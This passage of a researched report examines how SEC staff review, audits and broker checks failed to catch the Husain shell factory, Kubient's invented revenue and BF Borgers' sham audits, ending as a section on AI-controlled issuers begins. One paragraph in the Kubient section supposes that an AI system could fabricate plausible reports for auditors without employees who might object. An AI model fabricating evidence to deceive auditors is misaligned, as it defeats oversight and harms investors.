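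Platt lists Nasdaq among those who agree that review needs rethinking, citing a 2025 report Nasdaq co-wrote that called the comment process cumbersome. But Nasdaq's own letter, by its chief legal officer, Zecca (2026), is much milder. He praises the "tremendous value" of review and asks the SEC to make it faster, perhaps with internal deadlines and standard procedures for comments. He says that companies have reported different practices in different industry offices, and that quick answers matter most after an issuer has launched its offering.

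Not all the law firms that wrote to the SEC want to end review, either. Sidley Austin (2026) proposes a shorter registration form for companies worth at least $5 billion that already have large institutional investors and an active private market in their shares. But these companies would still have to submit their documents confidentially for staff review at least 45 days before filing publicly. SpaceX's confidential stage lasted only 51 days, so the proposal would mainly shorten the document.

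Cooley took both MapLight and Navan public, which gave it more practical experience of automatic effectiveness than most firms. Its eight recommendations, which Peinsipp, Avina and colleagues summarise, concern what companies may say before an IPO, how employees can sell their shares, and access to shelf registration. None would make staff review optional. Lucosky Brookman (2026), a firm with many small-company clients, wrote in April that the SEC was no longer the main bottleneck for well-prepared companies, and that exchanges, particularly Nasdaq, were tightening their listing rules.

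Investor advocates oppose the broader programme. Better Markets (2026), a non-profit group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, defends the limits on publicity before an IPO partly because they give the SEC time to examine the filing before the company starts promoting its shares. It also disputes the claim that regulation has driven companies away, citing research by Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu, who found that removing all the regulatory costs added since 2000 would not have reversed the decline in IPOs because private funding had become so plentiful. In October 2026, a group of legislators made a similar argument about private markets when they urged the SEC to withdraw its proposals.

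This evidence weakens the argument that deregulation would bring back IPOs. It does not settle Platt's narrower complaint that review is not worth the months it takes, because review could be wasteful even if abolishing it would persuade few extra companies to go public.

A harder problem for an opt-out is that it might attract companies that expect the staff to ask about something they cannot explain, as well as companies with clean accounts and impatient underwriters. In a separate letter about shelf registration, Better Markets (2026) warns that schemes to inflate and dump shares are easier to run when staff and underwriters check less. Platt could reply that investors would know which companies had opted out and could demand a lower price or refuse to buy. That protection would be strongest in large offerings, where professional investors set the price, and weakest in small ones sold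 directly to the public.

The shutdown offers some evidence against Platt's view that private parties can take over the SEC staff's review work. When the staff stopped reviewing, Nasdaq generally limited IPO listings to companies that had already been through most of the SEC's process, rather than vetting prospectuses itself. The bankers and lawyers Davis Polk knew of did much the same. This suggests that private parties rely on staff review more than Platt's argument allows. But they had only six weeks to adapt. Nasdaq said it was willing to discuss other safeguards if the shutdown continued, and a permanent change would give everyone time to develop them.

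### The proposed change to the default

The SEC's May 2026 proposal deals with a smaller part of the problem. At present, a new registration statement without a delaying amendment starts the 20-day clock, even if the issuer left the amendment out by mistake. The law firm SRFC explains that the proposed version of Rule 473 would apply the delay automatically unless the issuer included a sentence saying that its statement would take effect under Section 8(a). The change would not apply to shelf registrations that take effect immediately.

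Ropes & Gray (2026) groups this with other "targeted modernizing amendments". For most issuers, it would only remove a paragraph they now copy onto the front page. Issuers would be slightly less likely to enter the 20-day route by accident, but they could still choose it just as easily. American CryptoFed, for example, could still have made the same threat, because adding one sentence would have started the 20-day period.

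The new default would also write into the SEC's rules the long-standing practice that a registration statement waits for the staff unless the issuer says otherwise. Congress set the opposite default in 1933. Platt's change to Rule 430A would be compatible with the new default, since an issuer could add the sentence and leave out the price. He was still asking for the change in early July, about six weeks after the SEC published its proposal.

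A&O Shearman expects final rules on the May proposal in early 2027, but the opt-out is further from adoption. Platt suggested it in reply to Atkins's general request for ideas, so the SEC would normally have to propose the amendment and invite comments before changing the rule. Until then, an issuer using the 20-day route for an ordinary IPO faces the old pricing problem, because the staff's relief covers only statements filed during the shutdown.

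## Hidden control that passed review: shell companies with nominee officers

Imran Husain, a Los Angeles promoter, secretly controlled eight small companies that completed SEC registration between 2008 and 2012. They went through the ordinary process, with no government shutdown in effect. In at least one case, SEC staff asked who had brought the investors together, received a false answer, and later declared the registration statement effective.

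The SEC's *First Amended Complaint* (2016) against Husain and his lawyer, Gregg Jaclin, gives the fullest account. Husain had pleaded guilty in 2014 to conspiring to obstruct the SEC. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Imran Husain et al* (Wright), a federal judge treated the main facts about Husain's control as undisputed. Jaclin settled the SEC's case in 2019 without admitting or denying its allegations.

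### What Husain was selling

A company with publicly tradable shares has value even if it does no business, because a private firm can merge into it and become public without its own IPO. Lawyers call this a reverse merger. Husain created companies to sell for this purpose, an operation the SEC called a "shell factory".

For each company, Husain chose a modest business idea and persuaded a friend, relative or acquaintance to be its chief executive in name only. The company's records then listed about 35 private investors. Most had paid with Husain's money, and some did not exist. The company next filed a Form S-1 so that these investors could resell their shares to the public.

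The registration statements did not name Husain, and they made three false claims. The first was that the named chief executive ran the company, often as its only officer, director and employee. The second was that the company would carry out its business plan, when Husain meant to sell it as an empty shell. The third was that the investors were independent people selling their own shares.

| Company | Claimed business | Shares registered | Days from filing to effectiveness | Later sale price |
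|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Image Concepts | Personal style advice | $49,893 | 17 | $215,000 |
| PR Complete | Online press releases | $45,700 | 70 | $240,000 |
| Ciglarette | E-cigarettes | $14,835 | 57 | $275,000 |
| Resume in Minutes | Online résumés | $13,370 | 77 | $350,000 |
| Rapid Holdings | Loans secured on cars | $40,900 | 98 | $367,000 |
| Movie Trailer Galaxy | Film trailer website | $14,049 | 161 | $370,000 |
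| Health Directory | Online health directory | $37,970 | 145 | $425,000 |
| Comp Services | Computer parts and services | $36,950 | 136 | Not sold |
| Counseling International | Online counselling | $38,170 | Stopped after 379 | Not sold |

The eight companies whose registration statements became effective registered about $254,000 of shares in total. Existing shareholders were selling the shares, so the companies would have received none of that money. Husain made his money from the sale of seven shells, for which buyers paid about $2.25 million in total, and Jaclin's firm earned nearly $225,000 in fees from those sales.

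New Image's registration took effect in 17 days with one amendment, so the staff probably gave it little or no review. The three registrations that took effect from 2011 onwards averaged 147 days, more than twice as long as the first five. The staff may have grown more suspicious, but slow replies from the companies could also have lengthened the later reviews.

### What the staff asked Movie Trailer Galaxy

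Movie Trailer Galaxy filed its S-1 on 15 October 2010 to register the resale of 843,800 shares at five cents each. The SEC staff's first letter, dated 12 November, contained 29 comments, which Movie Trailer Galaxy (2010) reproduced in its reply. The offering was worth about $42,000, but it drew more comments than the average of 22 that Deloitte found in its recent sample of IPOs.

In their first comment, the staff said the company still appeared to be a blank-cheque company, meaning one with no real business plan except perhaps to merge with another firm. The company had no operations, revenue or contracts, and its only asset was $42,246 in cash. The staff told it either to follow the special rules for such companies or to explain in detail why those rules did not apply. They also asked whether it had any merger plans.

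The second comment came very close to exposing the hidden control. The staff had noticed that many of the selling shareholders also appeared in the filings of Ciglarette, Rapid Holdings and Resume in Minutes. All four companies used the same law firm and auditor. The staff asked "how and by whom these selling shareholders were identified and brought together", and for the names of any promoters involved.

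The company replied that two of the four chief executives were close family friends and that others planned to share email marketing lists. It did not say who had found the shareholders, so the staff repeated the question on 3 January 2011.

In the next reply, which Jaclin signed, Movie Trailer Galaxy (2011) said that each company's chief executive had identified its shareholders, and that the shareholders were connected to the company only as investors. It also denied being a blank-cheque company, arguing that it had a specific plan and had built a website.

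An SEC (2011) index page lists another staff letter to the company in February. The registration statement took effect on 25 March, nine weeks after Jaclin's reply.

The staff's questions had some effect. The company cut the number of shares it was registering by two-thirds after the staff objected that the sale looked like an offering by the company itself. It also agreed to disclose the connections among the chief executives and stated that it had no merger plans. It ended up registering $14,049 of stock, less than the $20,000 it expected to spend on the registration, which made little commercial sense unless its real aim was to become a public company.

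By the time the SEC staff connected the four companies, three of their registration statements had already become effective. Two more of Husain's companies, Health Directory and Comp Services, later passed review with Jaclin's firm as their lawyers.

### How investigators reached Husain

The investigation seems to have begun with PR Complete, a company Husain had already sold. It became YesDTC Holdings after its merger in December 2009, and its new chief executive ran a pump-and-dump scheme, in which insiders promote a stock and then sell it at the inflated price. By August 2012, the SEC was investigating the company and had subpoenaed PR Complete's former nominal chief executive.

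She told Husain about the subpoena. He coached her to leave his name out of her testimony, and the SEC alleged that Jaclin advised him on what she should say. The two men had also arranged for a consultant to delete emails between Husain and Jaclin's firm. Husain's ninth company, Counseling International, filed its registration statement in the same month as the subpoena.

The company amended that statement four times, but the SEC never declared it effective. On 22 August 2013, the SEC (2013) issued a stop order with the company's consent because the filing concealed who controlled and promoted the company and misdescribed its former chief executive's departure. Michele Layne, who directed the SEC's Los Angeles office, said the agency rarely had a chance to prevent harm "before shares are even sold".

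Eight months later, the SEC (2014) stopped Comp Services from selling more shares under its registration statement, which had been effective for almost two years. Comp Services had hidden who controlled it and had reported revenue it never earned. Each order also barred the company for five years from using Rule 506, the main exemption for private sales.

The first false registration statement took effect in April 2008. More than four years passed before the subpoena, more than five before the first stop order, and eight before the SEC (2016) announced fraud charges. Because of the delay, Husain's sales of New Image and PR Complete, for $455,000 together, were too old to count towards his civil penalty.

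Wright set the penalty at $1,757,000 and barred Husain from running a public company or taking part in penny-stock offerings for seven years. The Ninth Circuit overturned the penalty in *USSEC V. IMRAN HUSAIN, ET AL* (2023). Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Summary Judgment Burden for SEC Penalties* explains that Husain had sworn that $287,500 of the money went to legal fees and other costs before he controlled it, so the amount he gained was still in dispute.

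The judgment against Jaclin required him to pay $40,473 and barred him from penny-stock offerings. It imposed no civil penalty because he was expecting a criminal sentence. He also agreed to a permanent ban on practising before the SEC, according to the SEC's *Microcap Attorney Settles Charges Related to Shell Factory Scheme* (2019).

### Why reading the filings was not enough

A reviewer who compares the parts of a filing can find only inconsistencies, and Husain's companies disclosed too little for many to arise. Each had one officer, a few tens of thousands of dollars and a short plan for a website, whereas WeWork's prospectus described a large business with hundreds of leases and a chief executive who did business with the company. The cash in Husain's companies was really in the bank, so even a correct audit of the balance would not have revealed who had supplied it.

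The filings contained noticeable mistakes. Movie Trailer Galaxy's S-1 warned that the company depended on an executive it mentioned nowhere else, who turned out to be the chief executive of a sister company. The staff also checked the "fully automated" website and found nothing newer than May. Jaclin and his client fixed or explained each problem. A real start-up with little money and an overworked lawyer could have made the same mistakes.

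The better clue was that the companies shared shareholders, a lawyer and an auditor, which no single document showed. The staff noticed this and asked the right question. But Corporation Finance reviewers rely on written answers, and checking this one would have required bank records or sworn testimony from the supposed investors. The Division of Enforcement can demand both, and could have done so in 2010 if someone had referred the matter.

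Husain admitted in his plea agreement that he kept his name off the filings because Jaclin had told him the SEC would probably not approve them otherwise. One person behind several tiny companies would have looked suspicious. The duty to name whoever controls an issuer therefore deterred Husain from controlling the companies openly, and the two men responded by hiding his role.

The duty also made the concealment easy to punish once it came out. Husain argued that he had misled only the SEC, since the supposed investors were part of the scheme. Wright rejected this because the false statements had also helped the shares reach public trading. He found "little doubt" that a reasonable investor would want to know who really led the companies. After buyers had begun paying for Movie Trailer Galaxy and Health Directory, both companies denied any merger plans in their filings, and Wright counted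 those denials as misstatements too.

The S-1s becoming effective did not make the sales legal, either. They registered shares that supposedly belonged to the investors but were really Husain's. Nobody had registered a sale by him, and he conceded that he had violated Section 5. When it asked for effectiveness, Health Directory, Inc. (2011) had acknowledged that a declaration by the staff would not prevent the SEC from acting later.

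### Blank-cheque rules and stock quotations

If Movie Trailer Galaxy had accepted the staff's description of it, it would have come under Rule 419, which covers blank-cheque companies that issue penny stock. These companies must keep the money and shares from an offering in escrow until they acquire a business, and must then offer investors a refund. Shares in escrow cannot trade freely, so the rule would have removed most of what Husain had to sell.

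Rule 419 does not apply to a company with a specific business plan, so a company can avoid the rule by filing a false one. SEC officials had known about this problem for years. Securities Law Blog's *SEC Footnote 32 and Sham S-1 Registration Statements* (2015) says that lawyers called these companies "footnote 32 shells", after a note in a 2005 SEC release, and that promoters had filed many such registrations. Their filings look much like those of honest start-ups with a little cash and no customers. According to Securities Law Blog's *SEC Files Proceedings Against 19 S-1 Companies and Suspends Trading on 255* (2014), the SEC had until then firmly held that Rule 419 also applied to shell and development-stage companies.

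After a small company's registration takes effect, its shares still need a broker to publish prices for them before they have a market. SEC Rule 15c2-11 requires the broker to obtain reasonably current information about the company before publishing prices. At the time, the broker then applied to FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, for clearance.

This should have been a second, independent check on Husain's companies, but the brokers and FINRA, like the SEC, depended on information from Husain and Jaclin. The brokers reviewed the registration statement that the SEC had already declared effective, along with questionnaires that repeated its false claims. When FINRA had questions about the applications, Jaclin helped answer them.

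The SEC tightened Rule 15c2-11 in 2020. Brokers generally need current, public information about a company to keep quoting its stock, and they can quote a shell company without a fresh review only for a limited time. The change makes it harder to keep a dormant shell on the market for years. It would do less to stop a company that files its reports on time but gives a false name for the person in charge, as Husain's did.

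The SEC can also suspend trading in a stock for up to ten business days, after which brokers usually have to satisfy the quotation rule again. It suspended YesDTC in November 2014, nearly five years after public sales of the renamed company's shares began. It suspended Movie Trailer Galaxy's successor in March 2014, a little over 16 months after public sales of its shares began. Securities Law Blog reported in 2014 that the SEC had also suspended trading in 255 shell companies in bulk. Suspending an inactive shell makes it less useful to the next promoter, but a suspension after a pump-and-dump comes too late to protect people who have already bought.

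### How common such cases are

Others ran schemes similar to Husain's. A group operating from Israel created and sold 15 shell companies between 2010 and 2014, according to Big If True's *SEC charges five in Israeli-run “shell factory” scheme* (2018). Five people and an audit firm agreed to pay about $2.2 million to settle. In another group of cases, reported by the finance magazine *CFO*, the SEC alleged that promoters had registered offerings by companies with "sham sole officers". Four of them, including Daniel McKelvey and Alvin Mirman, pleaded guilty to related criminal charges.

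The SEC sometimes recognised hidden control because it had seen the same pattern before. Securities Lawyer 101 describes near-identical notices against First Xeris and Visual Acumen, two companies that openly called themselves shells but, the SEC alleged, hid who controlled them. A third issuer, Orion, claimed to be a storage business. The stop order against it was only the SEC's 21st in two decades, according to BrokeAndBroker's *SEC Issues Only 21st Stop Order In Two Decades*. This small number is weak evidence of how often hidden control occurs, because it counts only the issuers that the SEC both caught and chose to stop this way.

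In July 2025, the SEC accused Philip Verges of directing the figurehead chief executives of three penny-stock companies, which issued shares with a market value of $112 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figurehead CEOs Helped $112 Million Stock Scheme, SEC Says* (2025). The alleged concealment is similar, but the case is weaker evidence about registration because a company can issue shares without taking a new offering through staff review.

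### The measures of 2025 and 2026

The SEC's Microcap Fraud Task Force, which handled fraud in very small companies, investigated Husain and Jaclin. In September 2025, the agency created a Cross-Border Task Force to pursue foreign-based companies that defraud US investors. Its first priorities include pump-and-dump schemes and the auditors and underwriters who help such companies reach US markets. The new task force could cover an operation like the Israeli one, but Husain and most of his companies were in the United States.

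The exchanges have focused on the size of listings. In the same month, Nasdaq proposed requiring companies that list on the basis of their income to have at least $15 million of shares in public hands, and companies operating mainly in China to raise at least $25 million in their IPOs. Very small listings are easier to manipulate because a few people can hold most of the tradable stock.

These minimums would not have stopped Husain, because he never needed an exchange listing to sell a shell. His largest registered offering was about $50,000, far below Nasdaq's proposed minimum of $15 million, and his buyers wanted stock that brokers could quote over the counter. A promoter today could still aim for that market, where the quotation rule matters more than the exchanges' standards.

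### Small sums and many accomplices

The Husain offerings were small, so they are limited evidence about larger ones. No underwriter had to stake its reputation on them, and no large investor had to be persuaded. The supposed investors were using Husain's cash, so the offerings did not show that he could raise even $50,000 from strangers. An issuer trying to raise $50 million would face bankers and fund managers who expect to meet the chief executive and ask detailed questions. A nominee might manage a short questionnaire but would find several days of those meetings much harder.

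The harm came after the offerings and was larger than the offerings themselves. Some buyers used the shells for market manipulation, according to the SEC's *Imran Husain, et al* (2017), which summarises Jaclin's criminal indictment. Other buyers put real businesses into the shells. One shell, Rapid Holdings, became Izea, whose shares were trading on Nasdaq when the SEC filed its amended complaint.

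Husain also needed many people's help. Each company required a chief executive, a lawyer, an auditor, about 35 names, and recruiters to find the people behind those names. Any of them could receive a subpoena, talk to a colleague or keep an email that others had deleted. The nominal head of PR Complete initially agreed to protect Husain, but he still pleaded guilty. Involving so many people made the scheme vulnerable once investigators started asking for testimony, but by then it had worked for more than four years.

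## What an audit checks: Kubient's invented revenue and BF Borgers' failed audits

Unlike SEC reviewers, auditors examine a company's own records and ask banks and customers to confirm what they find. The audit is therefore the main check of an issuer's figures against outside evidence. It posed little risk to Imran Husain's shell companies because their few thousand dollars really were in the bank. Kubient, an advertising technology company that went public in 2020, had to lie to its auditor, and the lie held up for about three and a half years. BF Borgers, an audit firm with hundreds of public clients, often did not do the audit work at all.

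### The accounts an issuer must supply

Section 7(a) of the Securities Act and items 25 and 26 of its Schedule A require an audited balance sheet and income statement. Item 11 of Form S-1 repeats the requirement, and Regulation S-X, the SEC's accounting rules, specifies the details. The number of years the statements must cover depends on the issuer's size and age. Foelak applied these provisions in the SEC's *In the Matter of the Registration Statement of American CryptoFed DAO LLC* (2023).

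| Issuer | Audited balance sheets | Audited income and cash flow statements |
|---|---|---|
| Larger company | Last two year-ends | Last three years |
| Emerging growth company in its IPO, or smaller reporting company | Last two year-ends | Last two years |
| Company less than one financial year old | One, no more than 134 days old at filing | From its founding to the balance sheet date |

A company that is a few months old can therefore satisfy the rule. Suppose founders set up a company on 1 March 2027 and have its books audited to 30 April. If the auditor finishes within a month, the company can submit its first draft on 1 June, when it is three months old. The April figures stay current until 11 September. A review of 128 days, as in the earlier four-round example, would last until 7 October, so the company would have to add newer figures before the review ended. These generally would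 not need an audit.

On 19 May 2026, the SEC proposed letting many more companies supply two years of accounts instead of three. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, only companies that have had a public float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and have filed reports for at least 60 months would still have to supply three. A first-time issuer has no such history, so on that definition even a company as large as SpaceX could go public with two years of accounts. The proposal would also excuse companies below these thresholds from having an auditor report on their internal controls. It would not affect emerging growth companies, whose allowances are set by statute. A separate proposal of 5 May would let public companies report every six months instead of every quarter, with matching changes to Regulation S-X. Neither proposal would remove the audit of the annual accounts.

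The auditor must be independent of the issuer, so it cannot own the issuer's shares, keep its books or accept a fee that depends on the result. It must also be registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under the SEC's supervision, the PCAOB writes the standards for these audits, inspects the firms and can fine them. Registration makes a firm subject to inspection but does not certify that its work is good.

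### From accepting the client to signing the opinion

An audit firm first decides whether to take the client. It checks its own independence, speaks to the previous auditor if there was one, and considers whether it trusts the company's management. It can refuse any client, which could matter to a company with unusual management. Firms can also accept clients too readily. The PCAOB (2023) found that Marcum, a mid-sized firm, took on 617 blank-cheque companies as new clients in the first ten months of 2021. Its audit reports for public issuers rose from 228 in 2020 to 741 in 2021. The PCAOB fined the firm $3 million for quality control failures, and the SEC fined it $10 million for related conduct, according to the PCAOB's *Imposing $3 Million Fine and Requiring First-Ever Changes to Supervisory Structure*.

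Next, the auditor learns how the business works and who owns and runs it, in order to judge where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. It interviews managers and directors, reads contracts and board minutes, and asks for a list of insiders and the companies they control. PCAOB standards also require the auditor to ask managers and the audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts) whether they know of any fraud or complaints. But the auditor's aim is to form an opinion on the accounts, and no standard requires a separate test of whether the named chief executive personally makes the decisions.

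The auditor then writes to banks to confirm balances and to customers to confirm what they owe. The replies must come straight back to the auditor so that the company cannot alter them. Under a standard that applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, the auditor may instead access the outside party's records directly, for example by logging in to the bank's system. If the company holds a significant amount of inventory, the auditor normally attends a count.

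Confirmation covers balances, so the auditor also tests individual transactions. For a sale, it might start with the contract, look for evidence that the company delivered the goods or service, and match the invoice to a payment. It usually tests a sample, focusing on large or unusual items. Under PCAOB standards, auditors should presume that revenue carries a risk of fraud, because companies often want to show growth.

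Near the end of the audit, the chief executive and finance chief sign a management representation letter confirming, among other things, that the records are complete and that they have told the auditor about any fraud they know of. The letter does not replace other evidence, but an auditor generally cannot give a clean opinion if the executives refuse to sign it. A second partner, who has not worked on the audit, reviews the main judgements. The firm then issues its opinion, which offers "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are free of material misstatement. If the auditor doubts that a young company can survive another year, it adds a paragraph saying so, but this does not prevent registration.

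An IPO prospectus often includes more recent quarterly figures, which auditors usually only review. In a review, the auditor mostly asks managers questions and looks for figures that seem odd, without confirming balances or testing sales. The auditor's liability under Section 11 covers its audit report but not its review of the later figures.

### What a first audit costs and how long it takes

Neither the SEC nor the PCAOB sets a fee or timetable for audits, and prices vary widely. As a rough guide, a company with one bank account and a few dozen transactions might wait several weeks and pay in the low tens of thousands of dollars, or less. Movie Trailer Galaxy expected to spend $20,000 on its entire registration, so its audit must have cost less than that. A start-up with employees, customers and two years of untidy books more often waits three to six months, and it can pay hundreds of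 thousands of dollars.

Later audits go faster because the firm knows the client and has already checked the opening balances. Kubient's officers signed their final letter to the auditor 88 days after its 2020 financial year ended on 31 December. A company can shorten the work by keeping orderly records, but it still has to wait for banks and customers to reply. Many audit firms are also busiest between January and March.

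### Kubient's $1.3 million

Kubient sold software for trading digital advertising. Its main selling point was Kubient Artificial Intelligence, or KAI, a tool meant to detect adverts viewed by software instead of people. By late 2019, Kubient was running short of money and had failed to attract private equity funds, according to the SEC (2024) complaint against its founder, Paul Roberts. Its net revenue for the first nine months of that year was $161,828.

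Roberts pleaded guilty to securities fraud. The Justice Department's charging document, *United States of America v. Paul Roberts* (2024), describes contracts he signed in October 2019 with another advertising technology company and its affiliate. Kubient would scan their data with KAI for up to $1.566 million, and the other company would supply Kubient with data services for $1.5 million. Neither side did the work, but they still paid each other.

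| Date in 2020 | Customer paid Kubient | Kubient paid customer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | $855,020.91 | |
| 31 January | | $255,019 |
| 28 February | | $100,000 |
| 26 August | | $500,000 |
| 4 November | | $445,317 |
| 6 November | $445,317.12 | |
| Total | $1,300,338.03 | $1,300,336 |

Kubient was $2.03 better off after ten months. It made the $500,000 payment 12 days after the IPO closed, so it may have used new shareholders' money to fund some of the revenue that had persuaded them to invest.

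Kubient counted the $1,300,338 as revenue for the first quarter of 2020, which made up 94 percent of the $1,381,913 it reported for that quarter in its IPO prospectus. The SEC puts the share at about 95 percent. In the prospectus, Kubient attributed the revenue to a successful test of KAI by two large clients. The day before the company publicly filed its registration statement, Roberts added a claim that KAI caught about 300 percent more fraud than the clients' existing suppliers.

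The statement took effect on 11 August 2020, 259 days after the first draft, and Kubient raised about $12.5 million. In December, it raised another $20.7 million through a second registration statement, which took effect one day after filing. The false revenue still made up 74 percent of the nine-month revenue in that document, and about 45 percent of revenue for the full year.

### What Roberts told the auditor

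When Roberts asked for invoices in November 2019, an employee warned him that "the audit will demand to see a report justifying the KAI activity". Roberts promised to get the customers' data but never did.

In February 2020, Roberts had another employee fill two folders, labelled with the customers' names, with Kubient's own data. A third employee ran a KAI report on the data and pointed out that the two customers' files were identical. The report also lacked figures for October and did not show the customers separately. In late March, with the deadline close, Roberts sent this employee invented totals and asked for new reports, supposedly as samples for bankers. When the employee asked for the underlying data, he replied that there was none and that any percentages would do.

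The new reports also had a mistake, since their October totals were too high to match the October invoices. At the contract prices, the totals come to exactly $497,080.12, the amount Roberts had first asked the customer to pay for October before invoicing a smaller sum. This suggests that the reports were based on the earlier amount. According to the SEC (2024) complaint against Joshua Weiss, Kubient's finance chief, and Grainne Coen, who chaired its audit committee, Weiss noticed the mismatch and asked Roberts whether to change the reports to fit the invoices, and Roberts agreed. Weiss, a former senior audit manager, sent the altered reports to the auditor on 26 March, along with the contract and invoices.

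In May, Weiss gave the auditor a memo saying that the customers had supplied their data. The SEC accepts that he was then relying on what Roberts had told him. On 2 July, the day of the public filing, Roberts and others signed a letter to the auditor saying that they knew of no fraud by management and that the company had fulfilled its contracts. Roberts signed similar letters in November 2020 and March 2021.

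### Why the auditor missed it

Kubient used false revenue to go public before an auditor had given an opinion on it. Its latest annual accounts were for 2019, when revenue was $177,635. The false revenue first appeared in the following quarter, which the auditor had only reviewed.

The full audit of 2020 was a better opportunity to catch the invented revenue, but it failed too. By then, all the customer's money had reached Kubient's bank account, so a confirmation from the bank would have been accurate. A letter to the customer might not have exposed it either. In December 2020, when Roberts offered to repeat the test, one of the customer's employees declined and wrote that the company had received "a ton of value".

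The auditor had some clues. Under the contract it had received, KAI would examine adverts after they had appeared, but the prospectus claimed that KAI had let clients avoid buying fraudulent ones. The invoices covered October to December 2019, while the prospectus put the test in the first quarter of 2020. The near-equal payments in both directions should also have raised questions if the auditor saw them together, though the prosecutors did not say whether it did. A request for the customer's own copy of the KAI reports would have been harder to satisfy, because Kubient had never sent any.

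On 22 December 2020, the day the second registration statement took effect, an employee who had helped develop KAI opened the data folders and realised that they held Kubient's data. He tried to talk to Weiss, who said he was too busy, and then told Coen that the company might have to restate its earnings. According to the SEC, she replied that "we could all get fired", and neither she nor Weiss told the auditor.

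The SEC alleges that they kept this from the auditor. Coen had invited the auditor to every audit committee meeting since at least May 2020 but did not invite it to the one on 7 January 2021, whose main topic was the KAI test. Nobody took minutes at that meeting. Weiss drafted minutes for the next one stating that the committee had last met in November, and Coen signed them. On 16 March, the auditor asked Coen whether she knew of any tips or complaints about the company's financial reporting, and she said no. Two weeks later, Kubient published its 2020 results with the auditor's approval.

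The auditor learned of the fraud in about September 2023, 33 months after the employee's warning. It resigned and withdrew its reports for 2020, 2021 and 2022. Kubient's shares had reached $16.26 in February 2021. They were worth about ten cents when they left Nasdaq in November 2023, and the company filed for bankruptcy in July 2024.

Roberts had received two $250,000 bonuses for the offerings. In September 2024, the SEC brought civil charges against all three executives, which it announced in *Paul D. Roberts, Joshua A. Weiss, and Grainne M. Coen* (2024). In March 2025, a judge sentenced Roberts to one year and one day in prison, followed by a year of supervised release, according to the Justice Department's *Former CEO Of Kubient, Inc. Sentenced To Prison*.

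### Is an audit harder to pass than staff review?

Kubient's case supports the view that an audit is the harder test, though by less than one might expect. Roberts only had to write a paragraph to get the KAI test into the prospectus, but he needed a cooperative customer, real payments, invoices, two sets of fake reports and several signed lies to get the revenue past the auditor. The employee's warning about the audit also shows that the requirement had some deterrent effect inside the company, though not on Roberts.

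The people he used to create the evidence were also his greatest risk, because they kept asking where the data was and one of them eventually found out. An AI system could produce plausible reports without involving an employee who might ask. It would still need a customer willing to send money and confirm the deal, unless it also controlled the customer.

But the audit's advantage depends on what the issuer is hiding. An auditor is well placed to detect a fake bank balance or a debt that the customer denies owing. It is much less likely to detect a lie that a counterparty supports, as Kubient's did. And if the accounts are accurate and the issuer misrepresents only who is in charge, most audit tests will find nothing wrong.

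### BF Borgers

Roberts had to deceive an auditor who was asking for evidence, but some issuers had an auditor who did little checking. On 3 May 2024, the SEC (2024) charged BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. In that period, 369 clients used the firm's audits and reviews in their filings. In at least 75 percent of those filings, the firm's work did not comply with PCAOB standards, and more than 500 of the filings contained audit reports that falsely claimed it did.

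According to the SEC's order, Borgers had staff copy a client's audit papers from the previous year and change the dates. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place and falsely stated that Borgers and a second reviewer had checked the work. A firm may not issue an audit report without that second review.

The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Both accepted permanent bans from practising before the SEC as accountants. SEC staff told the firm's clients to hire new auditors, and companies with pending registration statements needed new audits of their accounts.

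BF Borgers was registered with the PCAOB, and its reports looked like those of other audit firms. SEC staff reviewing a prospectus normally see the auditor's report but not the papers behind it, so they had no obvious reason to question one from this firm. Issuers choose and pay their auditors, so an issuer that wants little scrutiny has an incentive to find a firm like this. Most of BF Borgers' clients may have been honest companies looking for a low price, and the SEC did not claim that their accounts were false, but nobody had properly checked them.

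The PCAOB's inspectors had noticed problems at BF Borgers. Daily Maverick's *Trump Media’s accounting firm accused of fraud, fined $14 million* (2024) reported that the most recent regulatory review of the firm's audits had found deficiencies in all of them. The firm still kept its clients, including Donald Trump's media company, until the SEC banned it.

### Inspection results and changes at the PCAOB

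The largest firms' inspection results have improved sharply since then. PCAOB inspectors' most serious finding is that a firm did not gather enough evidence to support its audit opinion. Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, reported that 8 percent of the Big Four audits inspected in 2025 had this deficiency, down from 20 percent in 2024 and 26 percent in 2023. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34 and 33 percent.

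These percentages do not describe all audits, because inspectors choose many of the audits they examine based on risk. The PCAOB (2026) found deficiencies in three of 64 Deloitte audits, but notes that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. An auditor can skip a necessary test on a company whose figures happen to be correct.

The improvement has also attracted suspicion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) points out that progress should slow as the deficiency rate approaches zero, but the Big Four's sped up. At Ernst & Young, the number of deficient audits fell from 18 out of 64 to three out of 64 in one year, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. That drop is too large to be chance. Better auditing could explain it, but so could inspectors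 choosing easier audits or judging them more leniently, and the rates alone don't show which.

The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July 2025, and Ellis (2026) reports that the regulator's leadership has since been replaced and its budget cut. Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) reports 39 SEC and PCAOB enforcement actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58 the year before. The SEC brought only two of the 39, and 84 percent of the PCAOB's came before Williams left. The PCAOB has also delayed a new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work.

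A small issuer is more likely to hire a small audit firm than one of the Big Four, so small firms' results matter more for it. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in October that audit quality had continued to improve across a broad range of firms in 2025. But the PCAOB inspects small firms less often. Firms that audit more than 100 public companies are inspected every year, and the rest once every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. A new company could hire a small firm, complete a four-month SEC review and spend the money it raised before the PCAOB next inspected its auditor.

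## Whether an AI-controlled issuer could get through

Legal scholars have debated since 2014 whether software can run a company with no human in charge. They mostly discuss whether such a company could own property, sign contracts and be sued. Few have considered whether it could sell shares to the public.

### Companies run by software

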